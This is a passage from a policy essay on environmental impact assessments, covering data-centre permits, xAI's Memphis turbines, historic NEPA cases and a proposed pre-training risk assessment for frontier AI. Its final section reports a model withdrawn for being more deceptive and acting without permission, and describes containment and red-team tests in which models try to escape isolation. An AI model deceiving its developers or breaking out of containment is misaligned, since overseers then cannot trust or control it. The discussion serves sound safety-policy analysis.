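A gigawatt campus may need new power lines and power stations, and other customers may pay for some of them. How much they pay depends on electricity tariffs, which a utility regulator sets separately from the assessment. An assessment could forecast the cost, but a rule on who pays does more to protect customers. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires large users to cover most of the cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely gets first Texas data center permit*.

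Cumulative effects are harder to assess. Le Goff's complaint that authorities assess one site at a time applies well beyond Europe, but it isn't obvious which projects an assessor should count. Large users have asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand is a little over 90. The chairman of the state's utility commission said much of this demand may never materialise, since developers can ask for power they end up not needing. An assessor who counted every request would predict more demand than the grid could meet, while one who counted only the data centres already running would leave out those still to come.

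Only a study of the whole region can deal with this properly, and Texas tried one. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott halted permits for data centres while the grid operator collected information on how the centres affect local communities. The state's environmental regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the grid operator's reports were due. Jagran reports that the regulator soon issued three air permits, including one for a gas plant to power SpaceX's $24 billion computing complex. By then the state had gathered the information but hadn't published its analysis.

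Secrecy also hinders assessment, because an assessor who doesn't know who will use a data centre, or what equipment they will install, has to guess how much power and cooling it needs. In Pine Island, Minnesota, the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued over the city's review of a site of more than 100 acres intended for Google. It alleged that the city had been unclear about the project's scope, had not studied its effects and had made no binding commitments to reduce them. In May 2026 a county court temporarily blocked construction while the case continued, according to *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026).

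Even an accurate study can go out of date because AI equipment changes quickly, and an operator may fit denser chips and stronger cooling a few years after approval. Onitiu and colleagues explain that the standard efficiency measures don't show this well because they are ratios. A site whose computers use 100 megawatts and whose cooling and other equipment use 36 has a power usage effectiveness of 1.36. If the site doubles in size, the ratio stays the same but its demand on the local grid doubles. If better software cuts the computers' use to 90 megawatts and nothing else changes, the ratio worsens to 1.40 even though the site uses less power. A condition that limits total megawatts or litres of water would avoid both problems.

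### Whether the review changes the project

Google's data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, is the clearest case in which a challenge to a review led to a different design. The Chilean authorities approved the project in 2020 with a cooling system that needed large amounts of water, in a region already very short of it. Opponents went to court that year. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval because the evaluation had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer under the city. That September Google said it would abandon the application and start a new one with an air-cooled design.

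The project therefore changed in the respect that its opponents cared about. But the original review had ended in approval of the water-cooled design, and it took a lawsuit, more than three years of waiting and a severe drought to change it. Air cooling also tends to use more electricity, so some of the burden may have moved from the aquifer to the grid. Google's new design needed its own approval, so four years after the first approval the company still had no permission to build it.

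Disputes over reviews have also affected power supply at Iver, through the binding commitments there, and may have affected siting in Imperial County. The Pine Island order has paused construction but hasn't yet changed the design.

All of these changes followed a lawsuit, so they are little evidence of what ordinary reviews achieve. A developer who expects an assessment may choose quieter fans before applying, and the assessment's effect then goes unrecorded. But the developer may have wanted quieter fans anyway. The high share of federal environmental assessments that find no significant impact can't be used to measure how often reviews improve projects, because it includes both projects that were harmless from the start and those that developers improved along the way.

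A better test would compare similar data centres in states that do and do not require a review, measuring how much each design changed between the developer's first proposal and the finished building. Without that comparison, the case for assessments rests on a few projects that did change and a plausible guess about the rest. This is enough to reject the claim that reviews only produce paperwork, but not to say how much benefit a typical review brings.

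### A legal limit instead of a study: xAI's turbines

Unlike a study under NEPA, a pollution permit sets limits that the operator must obey. Under the US Clean Air Act, a major source of pollution needs a permit before anyone builds or operates it, and the permit sets strict limits and requires pollution controls (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2026). Private citizens can sue a company that breaks the rules. The dispute over xAI's gas turbines near Memphis tests how well this system works in practice.

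xAI first ran as many as 35 turbines at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. After the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, objected that they had no permits, the company removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi.

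The NAACP sued over the Southaven plant on 14 April 2026. It alleged that xAI had at least 27 turbines there without permits, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. It also alleged that each year the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) stresses that these are allegations, not findings. They are plausible, though. If the turbines ran all year, the nitrogen oxide figure would imply about 0.1 kg per gigajoule of electricity, close to the gas factor that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid use.

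The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice, a legal group representing the NAACP. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available pollution controls and impose financial penalties.

xAI replies that the turbines are temporary and mobile, because they sit on flatbed trailers, and so need no permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted this in July 2025. The NAACP answers that the machines weigh 200,000 pounds and that xAI has wired them to transformers and connected them to gas and water pipes. xAI also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional.

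In June 2026 the US government asked to join the case to have it dismissed. The Justice Department said the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power to AI work that supports the military, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). It also said that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had decided none was needed. The government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that a court must dismiss it, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. If the government's argument succeeds, private citizens will be able to enforce the Clean Air Act only when the government lets them.

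Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on 19 October. She let it join the case but found that no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act gives it the right to end a citizen suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October she refused xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not mobile because of their size and because they aren't "self-propelled or intended to be propelled" while running. The regulator responded that the ruling does not bind it because it is not a party to the case. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government asked on 30 November for permission to appeal.

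None of this had stopped the turbines. In May the NAACP asked for an order to shut them down during the case, but the court had not decided on the request by the end of October. Batt reports 33 turbines by mid-April and 46 by May, and the exemption addressed in the October ruling covered 69 by then. The NAACP's estimate of the possible nitrogen oxide emissions also rose, to more than 5,000 tons a year.

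Satellite data also provide some independent evidence of the pollution. Myers (2026), in *Study*, reports that researchers using a NASA satellite estimated that since February 2026 the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions have averaged about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates. The exact multiple is uncertain because Myers only briefly summarises a newspaper's account, and because satellite estimates require separating the plant's pollution from that of nearby roads and industry.

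The permit system has the same weakness as the screening decisions at Iver and in Nevada. An official's early choice of category, here "mobile", determined whether the protections applied. Penalties may also fail to deter a company in a hurry. xAI told investors that it could be fined up to $6.1 million for building at Southaven without the water permits, about 0.03 per cent of the $20 billion it plans to spend there.

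But the legal limit seems to have influenced what xAI builds next. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger plant that has a permit, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board upheld the permit for that plant's 41 permanent turbines after a hearing in November. The neighbours will still live beside a large gas plant, but they will be able to hold its owner to a numerical limit.

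## Earlier impact statements for dangerous research

Impact assessments routinely cover noise and exhaust fumes, but the harm people fear most from a frontier training run is one that is unlikely but could be enormous. Americans have gone to court over research with that kind of risk before. Three of the cases concerned engineered bacteria, a particle collider and a laboratory for viruses such as Ebola. In the bacteria and laboratory cases, judges or outside experts found that the government had hardly studied the accident people feared.

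### Bacteria against frost

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein around which ice crystals form, so their host plants suffer frost damage at temperatures just below freezing. The bacteria cause an estimated $1 billion a year in crop losses, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for the protein. They hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural ones on a crop and protect it from light frosts.

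To find out, they had to spray the bacteria on a field. At the time, nobody was known to have deliberately released an organism containing recombinant DNA, which is DNA cut and rejoined in a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, funded such work at Berkeley, so the university needed NIH's approval for the test. That approval was a federal action under NEPA. Judge J. Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington described how NIH had handled the approval in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985).

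NIH had banned all such releases in its 1976 guidelines. In the accompanying EIS, it warned that an escaped organism might find a niche, multiply and keep spreading after the experiments had stopped. In 1978 NIH let its director waive the ban case by case. In two short environmental assessments of the change, it said almost nothing about the possible effects of a waiver.

Lindow and Panopoulos applied in September 1982. NIH's committee of scientific advisers raised questions about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall, then voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions. The director thought the vote too close and asked for more work. The applicants cut their plan from six sites to one, and the committee approved it by 19 votes to none. The director gave his permission in June 1983. He had already approved two field tests of engineered crops, but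 neither had gone ahead.

In September 1983 Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends, and several allies sued NIH. According to *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment* (Coyne, 2023), Peter Raven, the director of the Missouri Botanical Garden, supported them with a sworn statement that the advisory committee had no ecologist to comment on the release. Judge John Sirica halted the test in May 1984, days before it was due to start (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1984). He wrote that his court was not competent to judge the science and had only to decide whether NIH should have written an impact statement. He also barred NIH from approving any other release at the institutions it funded.

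### What the appeals court required and refused

The only record of NIH's thinking about the spread of the bacteria was one sentence in the committee's minutes, which the committee had copied almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. In it, the committee accepted that insects or the wind might carry some bacteria away, but said that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. Wright pointed out that nobody had considered what those few cells might do, although NIH had named this hazard in its own impact statement in 1976.

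The government's lawyers believed that NIH had done the analysis but hadn't put it in a document with the right title. The court rejected this and upheld the ban on the Berkeley test. NIH had to seriously evaluate the risk that escaping bacteria would disrupt ecosystems, and then decide whether the test needed a full impact statement. It couldn't avoid this by saying the effects were unknown, because the regulations of the time listed highly uncertain or unknown risks among the reasons for writing a full statement.

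The court refused the rest of what the foundation wanted. It lifted the ban on other approvals. It held that NIH had not needed an impact statement when it created the waiver in 1978, because the director could still turn down every application. It also declined to order a programmatic assessment, a single study of the whole class of experiments. Wright thought such a study would be helpful, and told NIH to consider writing one and to give reasons if it didn't. But NIH could lawfully go on deciding case by case if it examined each case properly.

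A third judge, George MacKinnon, agreed with the result but criticised the foundation for sending no comments when NIH published notice of the experiment and invited them. He thought that NIH would probably have answered the foundation's objections, which might have made the lawsuit unnecessary. The majority excused the foundation's silence because the question was so important to the public. MacKinnon's complaint is still reasonable, since NIH's director had held the experiment back in 1982 when some of the advisers had doubts, and the scientists had then made it smaller. MacKinnon also warned of a "national catastrophe" if litigation delayed genetic engineering as it had delayed nuclear power plants and the Alaska pipeline, and he opposed a programmatic study because opponents could use it to stall.

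Companies that received no NIH money could submit experiments to NIH voluntarily, and Sirica had declined to stop NIH from approving those. The foundation tried again and lost in June 1985, when another judge found no legal basis for halting the NIH process, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported. It also failed to obtain a new study of NIH's research guidelines when a federal court ruled in 1989 that the risks had not grown beyond those in the old impact statement, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989).

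### The wait, and what the field test found

Lindow planted his potatoes near Tulelake, California, on 29 April 1987, nearly four years after NIH had approved the test.

NEPA caused only part of the delay. Coyne writes that after the injunction, Lindow spent about two years on further research while outside agencies reviewed the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Bacterium Test Delayed* reports that by May 1986 he also had permits from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but the university postponed the test to reassure residents and potato farmers. In August, residents and Rifkin's foundation obtained a restraining order from a California court, arguing that the state's agriculture department had not complied with CEQA. The university settled by agreeing to wait until spring while further studies took place.

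Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company that had funded some of Lindow's work, wanted to test similar bacteria on strawberries. In November 1985, the EPA announced that it had approved the company's field tests (EPA, 1985), but they didn't begin until 24 April 1987. Some of this delay was the company's fault. It had not consulted local officials in Monterey County, where the board of supervisors blocked the test, and it had applied the bacteria to trees on its roof without permission. The EPA fined it $13,000 and suspended its permit for a time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*.

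The bacteria stayed on or near the sprayed plants and were later eradicated. After two early frosts, the treated potatoes had 80 per cent less injury than untreated ones. However, Lindow concluded that his bacteria protected plants little better than natural strains that also lack the protein, and one of those strains became the commercial product.

Whether or not the review made anyone safer, it produced knowledge about the question NIH had skipped. Researchers sprayed an unengineered strain at Tulelake and counted the living cells that drifted away. The number fell exponentially with distance, and cells that reached neighbouring plants through the air survived less than a tenth as well as those sprayed directly onto leaves. The EPA's permit also required measurements of drift and surveys of plants, soil, insects and water. But much of the useful evidence could come only from the release.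 *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, found that greenhouse studies are poor predictors of behaviour in the field and that small field tests are often the only way to evaluate the risks of commercial use. The reduction from six sites to one came after doubts within NIH's own committee, before anyone had sued.

The delay to this particular product seems to have done farmers little harm, since a natural strain worked about as well. It may have harmed other research more. Winston Brill, the research head of a biotechnology company, said in *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) that "more than a handful of companies" had stopped work on engineered microbes. The industry's trade association asked its members about this but got too few answers to confirm it. A year after the tests, some analysts blamed the controversy for scaring off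 investors, while others thought the stock market crash of October 1987 had mattered much more.

Baskin also reports that while the courts held up the engineered strains, both Lindow and the company ran outdoor tests of frost-retarding bacteria they had made with older methods, using chemicals or radiation. Those methods were cruder and less predictable than deleting one gene, but largely unregulated. Another firm, Mycogen, killed its engineered bacteria before spraying them, which its president called "a technical solution to what is basically a social problem". Killing the bacteria probably did reduce the risk of spread, but switching to older methods did not. The review applied to a technique, so researchers could avoid it by making a similar organism another way.

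### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

The Berkeley test came under NEPA because a federal agency could block it. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who lived in Hawaii, tried to apply the same law to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), on the border of France and Switzerland. The LHC smashes beams of subatomic particles together in a ring 27 kilometres around. It belongs to CERN, a research organisation that 20 European states governed at the time.

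Sancho and Wagner alleged that the collisions might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. The collisions might produce a "strangelet", a particle of unfamiliar matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. They might also create a microscopic black hole that would consume the Earth, or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole) that would start a runaway reaction. Sancho and Wagner argued that the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the machine, had to comply with NEPA before it started.

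In September 2008, Chief Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* because the project was not a "major Federal action". She first considered its federal funding. The two agencies had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent. Courts have never set a fixed threshold, but earlier rulings had found federal shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 per cent too small. The agencies also planned to spend well over $100 million on running the machine, but Gillmor excluded this money because they had not yet irreversibly committed it.

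She then considered how much control the United States had over the project. It had helped to build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but couldn't vote, and it had no part in decisions about money, management or operation. Sancho and Wagner disputed this at the hearing, but gave the court no substantive written evidence. Gillmor also rejected their claim under Europe's precautionary principle, because the principle had never become part of American law.

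Under this reasoning, an agency that holds less than a tenth of a project and has no vote has no duty to study it under NEPA, however severe the harm opponents fear. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not enacted NEPA so that the debate could take place in federal court.

The federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on a different ground, standing, which requires a person who sues to show an actual or imminent injury. In an unpublished decision, the judges held that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough. They added that the US government had no control over CERN, so it would not have been at fault even for a real injury, and an American impact statement would not have prevented one.

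The lawsuit neither delayed the collider nor produced a safety study. CERN sent the first beams round the ring on 10 September 2008, sixteen days before Gillmor's order. The government defended the machine with a review by CERN's own safety group, which concluded that there was no basis for concern. Its main argument was that cosmic rays, particles from space, have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years at energies as high as the LHC's or higher, and the Earth still exists. The review can reasonably be criticised because CERN was assessing its own machine. A NEPA assessment would have had the same problem, because agencies also study projects that they want to carry out.

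Sancho's case is the closer precedent for most frontier training runs, because a company that trains a model with its own money and without a federal permit has less federal involvement than CERN had. The definition of a federal action that Congress adopted in 2023 also makes federal control even more important.

### Boston's high-containment laboratory

In 2003 NIH awarded Boston University a grant to build a laboratory for dangerous infectious diseases. Part of it would operate at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, where researchers in pressurised suits handle viruses such as Ebola and Marburg. The university chose a site in the South End, a densely populated part of Boston. Supporters wanted the laboratory close to the university's hospital and scientists, but many neighbours objected to the location.

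The federal grant and the state's permits each led to a review. NIH completed its EIS in December 2005 and found that the laboratory would pose a negligible risk to the public. Its worst case was a release of anthrax, which can kill people who inhale it but doesn't normally pass from one person to another. The analysis therefore left out an outbreak that begins with one infected worker and spreads through the city. It was plausible that a worker would be infected, since three researchers at the university had caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, in 2004 while working with what they believed was a harmless strain.

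Residents sued in state and federal court. In December 2007, the state's highest court ruled for them in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority*, holding that Massachusetts had been wrong to accept the university's environmental report because it had examined neither the release of a contagious organism nor whether the harm would be smaller at another site. Construction was already well under way, and neither the lawsuits nor the ruling stopped it.

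NIH had meanwhile tried to repair its own study. In the summer of 2007 it published a draft that used computer models to compare outbreaks of several contagious diseases at urban, suburban and rural sites, and it concluded that the Boston site was no more dangerous than the others. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to check the work. In November the council's committee reported that the draft was "not sound and credible", had not properly developed worst-case scenarios, and contained too little information to compare the sites. The committee was criticising the evidence for the Boston site, and it acknowledged that high-containment laboratories had operated successfully in other cities.

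NIH started again with a panel of outside experts, and the Research Council's committee commented on the methods as the work progressed. The final risk assessment of July 2012 covered 13 disease-causing organisms and compared Boston with a suburban site and a rural one. It analysed possible accidents, such as needle injuries, spills and a severe earthquake, and estimated how many people an escaped organism might infect. NIH concluded that the risk to the public was very low at all three sites. In September 2013 Judge Patti Saris of the federal court in Boston held that the assessment satisfied NEPA, and ended the federal case.

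The highest-level work began in 2018, fifteen years after the grant and about ten years after the building was finished. The federal lawsuit can't explain the last five of those years, when the laboratory was still in state litigation and then needed approval from federal health officials and the city's public health commission. Even without a lawsuit, not all the work would have begun in 2008, because a laboratory of this type needs long testing before it can handle dangerous viruses.

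The review produced more safety knowledge here than in either of the other cases. The 2005 study covered anthrax, although the public was asking about contagion. The 2012 study covered contagion, using assumptions that outsiders could examine. The laboratory still stayed in Boston, where NIH and the university already had a finished building and strong reasons to prefer that site. An honest comparison of sites would have been much more useful in 2004.

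The delay kept a laboratory worth around $200 million from doing the work that had justified it for years. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the largest on record, its scientists still couldn't use live Ebola virus there. Other American laboratories could, so it is hard to say how much medical research suffered. NIH could have avoided much of the delay by studying a contagious disease from the start. The residents' lawsuits therefore don't fit the definition of a delay tool, even though the laboratory opened where the university had always wanted it.

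### The worst-case rule and its replacement

The dispute in Boston was partly about how far an agency must go in considering possible disasters. NIH's critics wanted it to analyse a credible bad outcome, but agencies fear that there will always be a worse one to consider. The text of NEPA contains no rule about unlikely catastrophes, and for most of the law's history the rule came from the Council on Environmental Quality.

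Under the council's 1978 regulations, an agency that lacked a fact it needed to choose sensibly had to find it out if it could do so at a bearable cost. If it couldn't, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk of going ahead without knowing. If it went ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" in its impact statement and indicate how probable the worst case was.

In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court considered a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers had declined to analyse the loss of a tanker's entire cargo because it thought this too unlikely. The court held that the Corps had to include the analysis and could report the low probability alongside it. In the same year, another appeals court required the Bureau of Land Management to consider that its weedkillers might cause cancer, because scientists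 disagreed about whether any dose was safe.

The rule usefully stopped agencies from concealing what they didn't know with reassuring language. But it set no limit on how bad an imagined accident could be. Somebody can always add a storm to the tanker accident, and then a failed rescue, and the resulting scenario may not help anyone choose between two harbours. The council withdrew the rule in 1986 for reasons of this kind.

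The replacement regulation required an agency to say what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects with methods that scientists generally accept. Agencies still had to consider catastrophes, because the regulation defined "reasonably foreseeable" effects to include catastrophic ones of low probability, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and that it wasn't "based on pure conjecture". Agencies also only had to do what was reasonable, a limit lawyers call the rule of reason.

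This shifted the argument from how bad an outcome could be to how good the evidence for it was. There are accident records for tankers, and past outbreaks and measured infection rates for viruses. There is much less evidence to support a forecast that an unbuilt AI model will cause a catastrophe. An agency working under the 1986 text could have called such a forecast conjecture, and the agency's critics could have replied with test results from earlier models. It is unclear which side a court would have believed.

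The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson*, the case about the ski resort on Sandy Butte. The appeals court had held that NEPA itself, as earlier judges had read it, imposed the worst-case duty, so the council could not remove the duty by amending a regulation. Justice Stevens disagreed, reasoning that the earlier rulings had required agencies to deal openly with uncertainty but not to describe the worst thing that could happen. He also thought that the council had good reasons for the change, because its old rule gave too much weight to highly speculative harms and could distort decisions.

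### How small a chance can an agency ignore?

The 1986 rule left open how improbable a disaster had to be before an agency could ignore it. Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, so the expected loss is 10 deaths. An agency that ignored every event with a chance below one in 100,000 would report no deaths, while a pure worst-case analysis would report 10 million. Neither figure measures how much the risk should count.

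The appeals court in Washington came close to this reasoning in *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a case about storing spent nuclear fuel. It held that an agency must consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences. The agency may dismiss the risk if the two taken together are minimal, but it can skip examining the consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero.

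That works when someone can estimate the probability. Nobody can do so for a deliberate attack, and the appeals courts disagree about such cases. After the attacks of September 2001, the group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study a terrorist attack on a planned store for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon power station in California. The commission refused. It said an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision and nobody could calculate the risk. It also said the group was really asking for a worst-case analysis, and that a public study of weak points would be dangerous.

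In 2006 the appeals court in San Francisco rejected all four reasons. It said the commission couldn't reasonably call an attack remote and speculative while putting a great deal of effort into defending nuclear sites against one. The commission could describe the risk in words if it couldn't put a number on it, and it still had to do the study even if secrecy limited what it could publish.

The appeals court in Philadelphia decided the opposite in 2009, when New Jersey wanted the commission to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing its licence. The judges relied on *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), which Gillmor also quoted against Sancho and Wagner. In that case the Supreme Court held that an agency need only study effects with a reasonably close causal connection to its action. The judges held that a terrorist attack breaks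 that connection, because the terrorist is responsible for it and the commission has no control over the airspace. They added that the commission had already studied severe reactor accidents and found that damage from sabotage would be no worse.

The Supreme Court has never resolved the split, and the commission followed the San Francisco ruling only in the western states where it was binding. For Diablo Canyon, the commission wrote an additional assessment, which found that even a successful attack would have no significant effect on the environment. The assessment confirmed the licence, and the commission kept the sensitive parts secret, even from the group whose case had led to it. The appeals court accepted this in 2011.

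The disagreement would matter for a model that somebody might steal or misuse. Under the Philadelphia court's reasoning, an agency that approved a training run could leave out the risk of a terrorist later using the model to make a weapon, but would find it harder to exclude an accident caused by the model itself. Under the San Francisco approach, the agency would probably have to consider both.

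### After the regulations

The council rescinded all of its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025, after President Trump directed it to propose doing so. The rescission removed the 1986 rule on catastrophes and did not revive the 1978 worst-case rule.

The remaining rules are the statute, court rulings and each agency's own procedures. The statute requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects but doesn't specify whether these include unlikely catastrophes. Two agencies can now treat the same remote danger differently, and courts have no common regulation to hold them to. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about how far their studies should go.

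An agency that ignored a possible catastrophe would still be taking a legal risk. The Berkeley case rested partly on regulations that are no longer in force, but also on the older principle that an agency acts unlawfully if it fails to consider an important part of the problem. That principle helps challengers most when the agency has already named the danger in writing, as NIH had in 1976. It would probably not help them if the agency had considered the danger briefly and given a plausible reason for setting it aside.

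## What an assessment of a training run would contain

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to finish an impact assessment before it starts a frontier training run. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that Congress require something close to one. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, companies would have to assess safety, alignment and security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Risk assessment is the first of five principles for legislation that Amodei (2026) offers as "an early outline" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

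An assessment of a training run could follow the steps of an ordinary impact assessment. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the computation it used to train its current best model.

### Which runs to assess

The simplest way to screen a run is by its size, which the developer must know in advance to reserve the chips. In April 2024 four US senators proposed that developers notify an oversight body before starting any run above 10²⁶ operations (*Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same figure but would cover only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, for presuming that a model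 poses systemic risk. The example run exceeds both thresholds.

Computation is an imperfect guide to danger, as ARI acknowledges, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Screening by expected capability would avoid this problem, but it requires choosing a measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*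 (2026). Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

Test results from an existing model are a more practical trigger. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Because of this evidence, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, regardless of the size of the job, and paused many jobs until they met the new standard.

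A trigger of this kind matters because frontier models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software strengthens the behaviour that scored well. One pretraining run can lead to several finished models with different dangers. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. The company still hoped to put the same pretrained model through more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An assessment of the pretraining run alone would have revealed little about either problem. A workable rule would therefore screen new pretraining by the amount of computation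 it uses, and further training by what the existing model can already do.

### Which dangers to study

ARI's list of risk domains is a reasonable starting point for scoping. It covers weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), hacking, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. It omits theft of the model, which makes several of these risks worse because a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the developer's safeguards.

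The dangers begin at different times, which affects what a study written before the run has to examine.

| Threat | When harm could begin | What the study would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | During training, if the model can reach outside systems | The previous model's hacking tests; routes out of the training environment |
| Biological misuse | After release or theft | How much the previous model helps a novice; the biology in the training data |
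| Loss of control | During training or internal use | The previous model's deception and unauthorised actions; how often monitors catch them |
| Theft | As soon as a partly trained model is worth stealing | Who can copy the weights, and how the developer would notice |

### The baseline and the alternatives

The natural baseline is the previous model, including its test results, incidents and safeguards. But a baseline also has to cover the future without the project, as it did at Sandy Butte, so a developer would have to describe what rivals' models will soon be able to do if it doesn't train its own. That comparison is relevant, but each company could use it to conclude that its own run adds no danger, even if the runs together add a great deal. The baseline would also go out of date quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its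 models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The main alternatives to the example run are to wait, to train a smaller model first, to stop at fixed points for tests, or to change the training data. Companies have recently chosen the first two. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to test its safeguards, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A smaller run costs less and produces evidence about the larger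 one, but the dangerous ability may appear only at the larger size.

Fixed stopping points partly address that weakness. An early version of OpenAI's safety policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective computation doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective computation is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. The tests included extra training meant to bring out dangerous skills, because a half-trained model may otherwise seem less able than it is.

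If the example run lasts 100 days at constant speed, and the algorithms are no better than last time, it will match the previous model's computation on day 10. Tests at every doubling would then fall on days 20, 40 and 80, with a final one on day 100. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests, which would put them on days 10, 40 and 100. Under that schedule, a skill that developed fully between day 12 and day 36, a threefold increase in computation, would go undetected until day 40, whereas a test on day 20 might detect it partly formed. A real example of such rapid development is *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, which developed fully over a fivefold increase in computation, according to the forum post *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

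A developer could also leave detailed virology out of the training data. This would make the model less useful to biologists, and the assessment should include that loss. Leaving out virology would do little to reduce the risk of hacking, because the knowledge that helps a model write good software also helps it find flaws in software.

### Mitigation and monitoring during the run

The mitigation would mostly be containment. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Restricted environments limit what a model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and outer barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out or to contact AI agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a better test than a written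 description of the barriers, but it uses models that already exist, and the barriers have to hold a new model that may be more capable.

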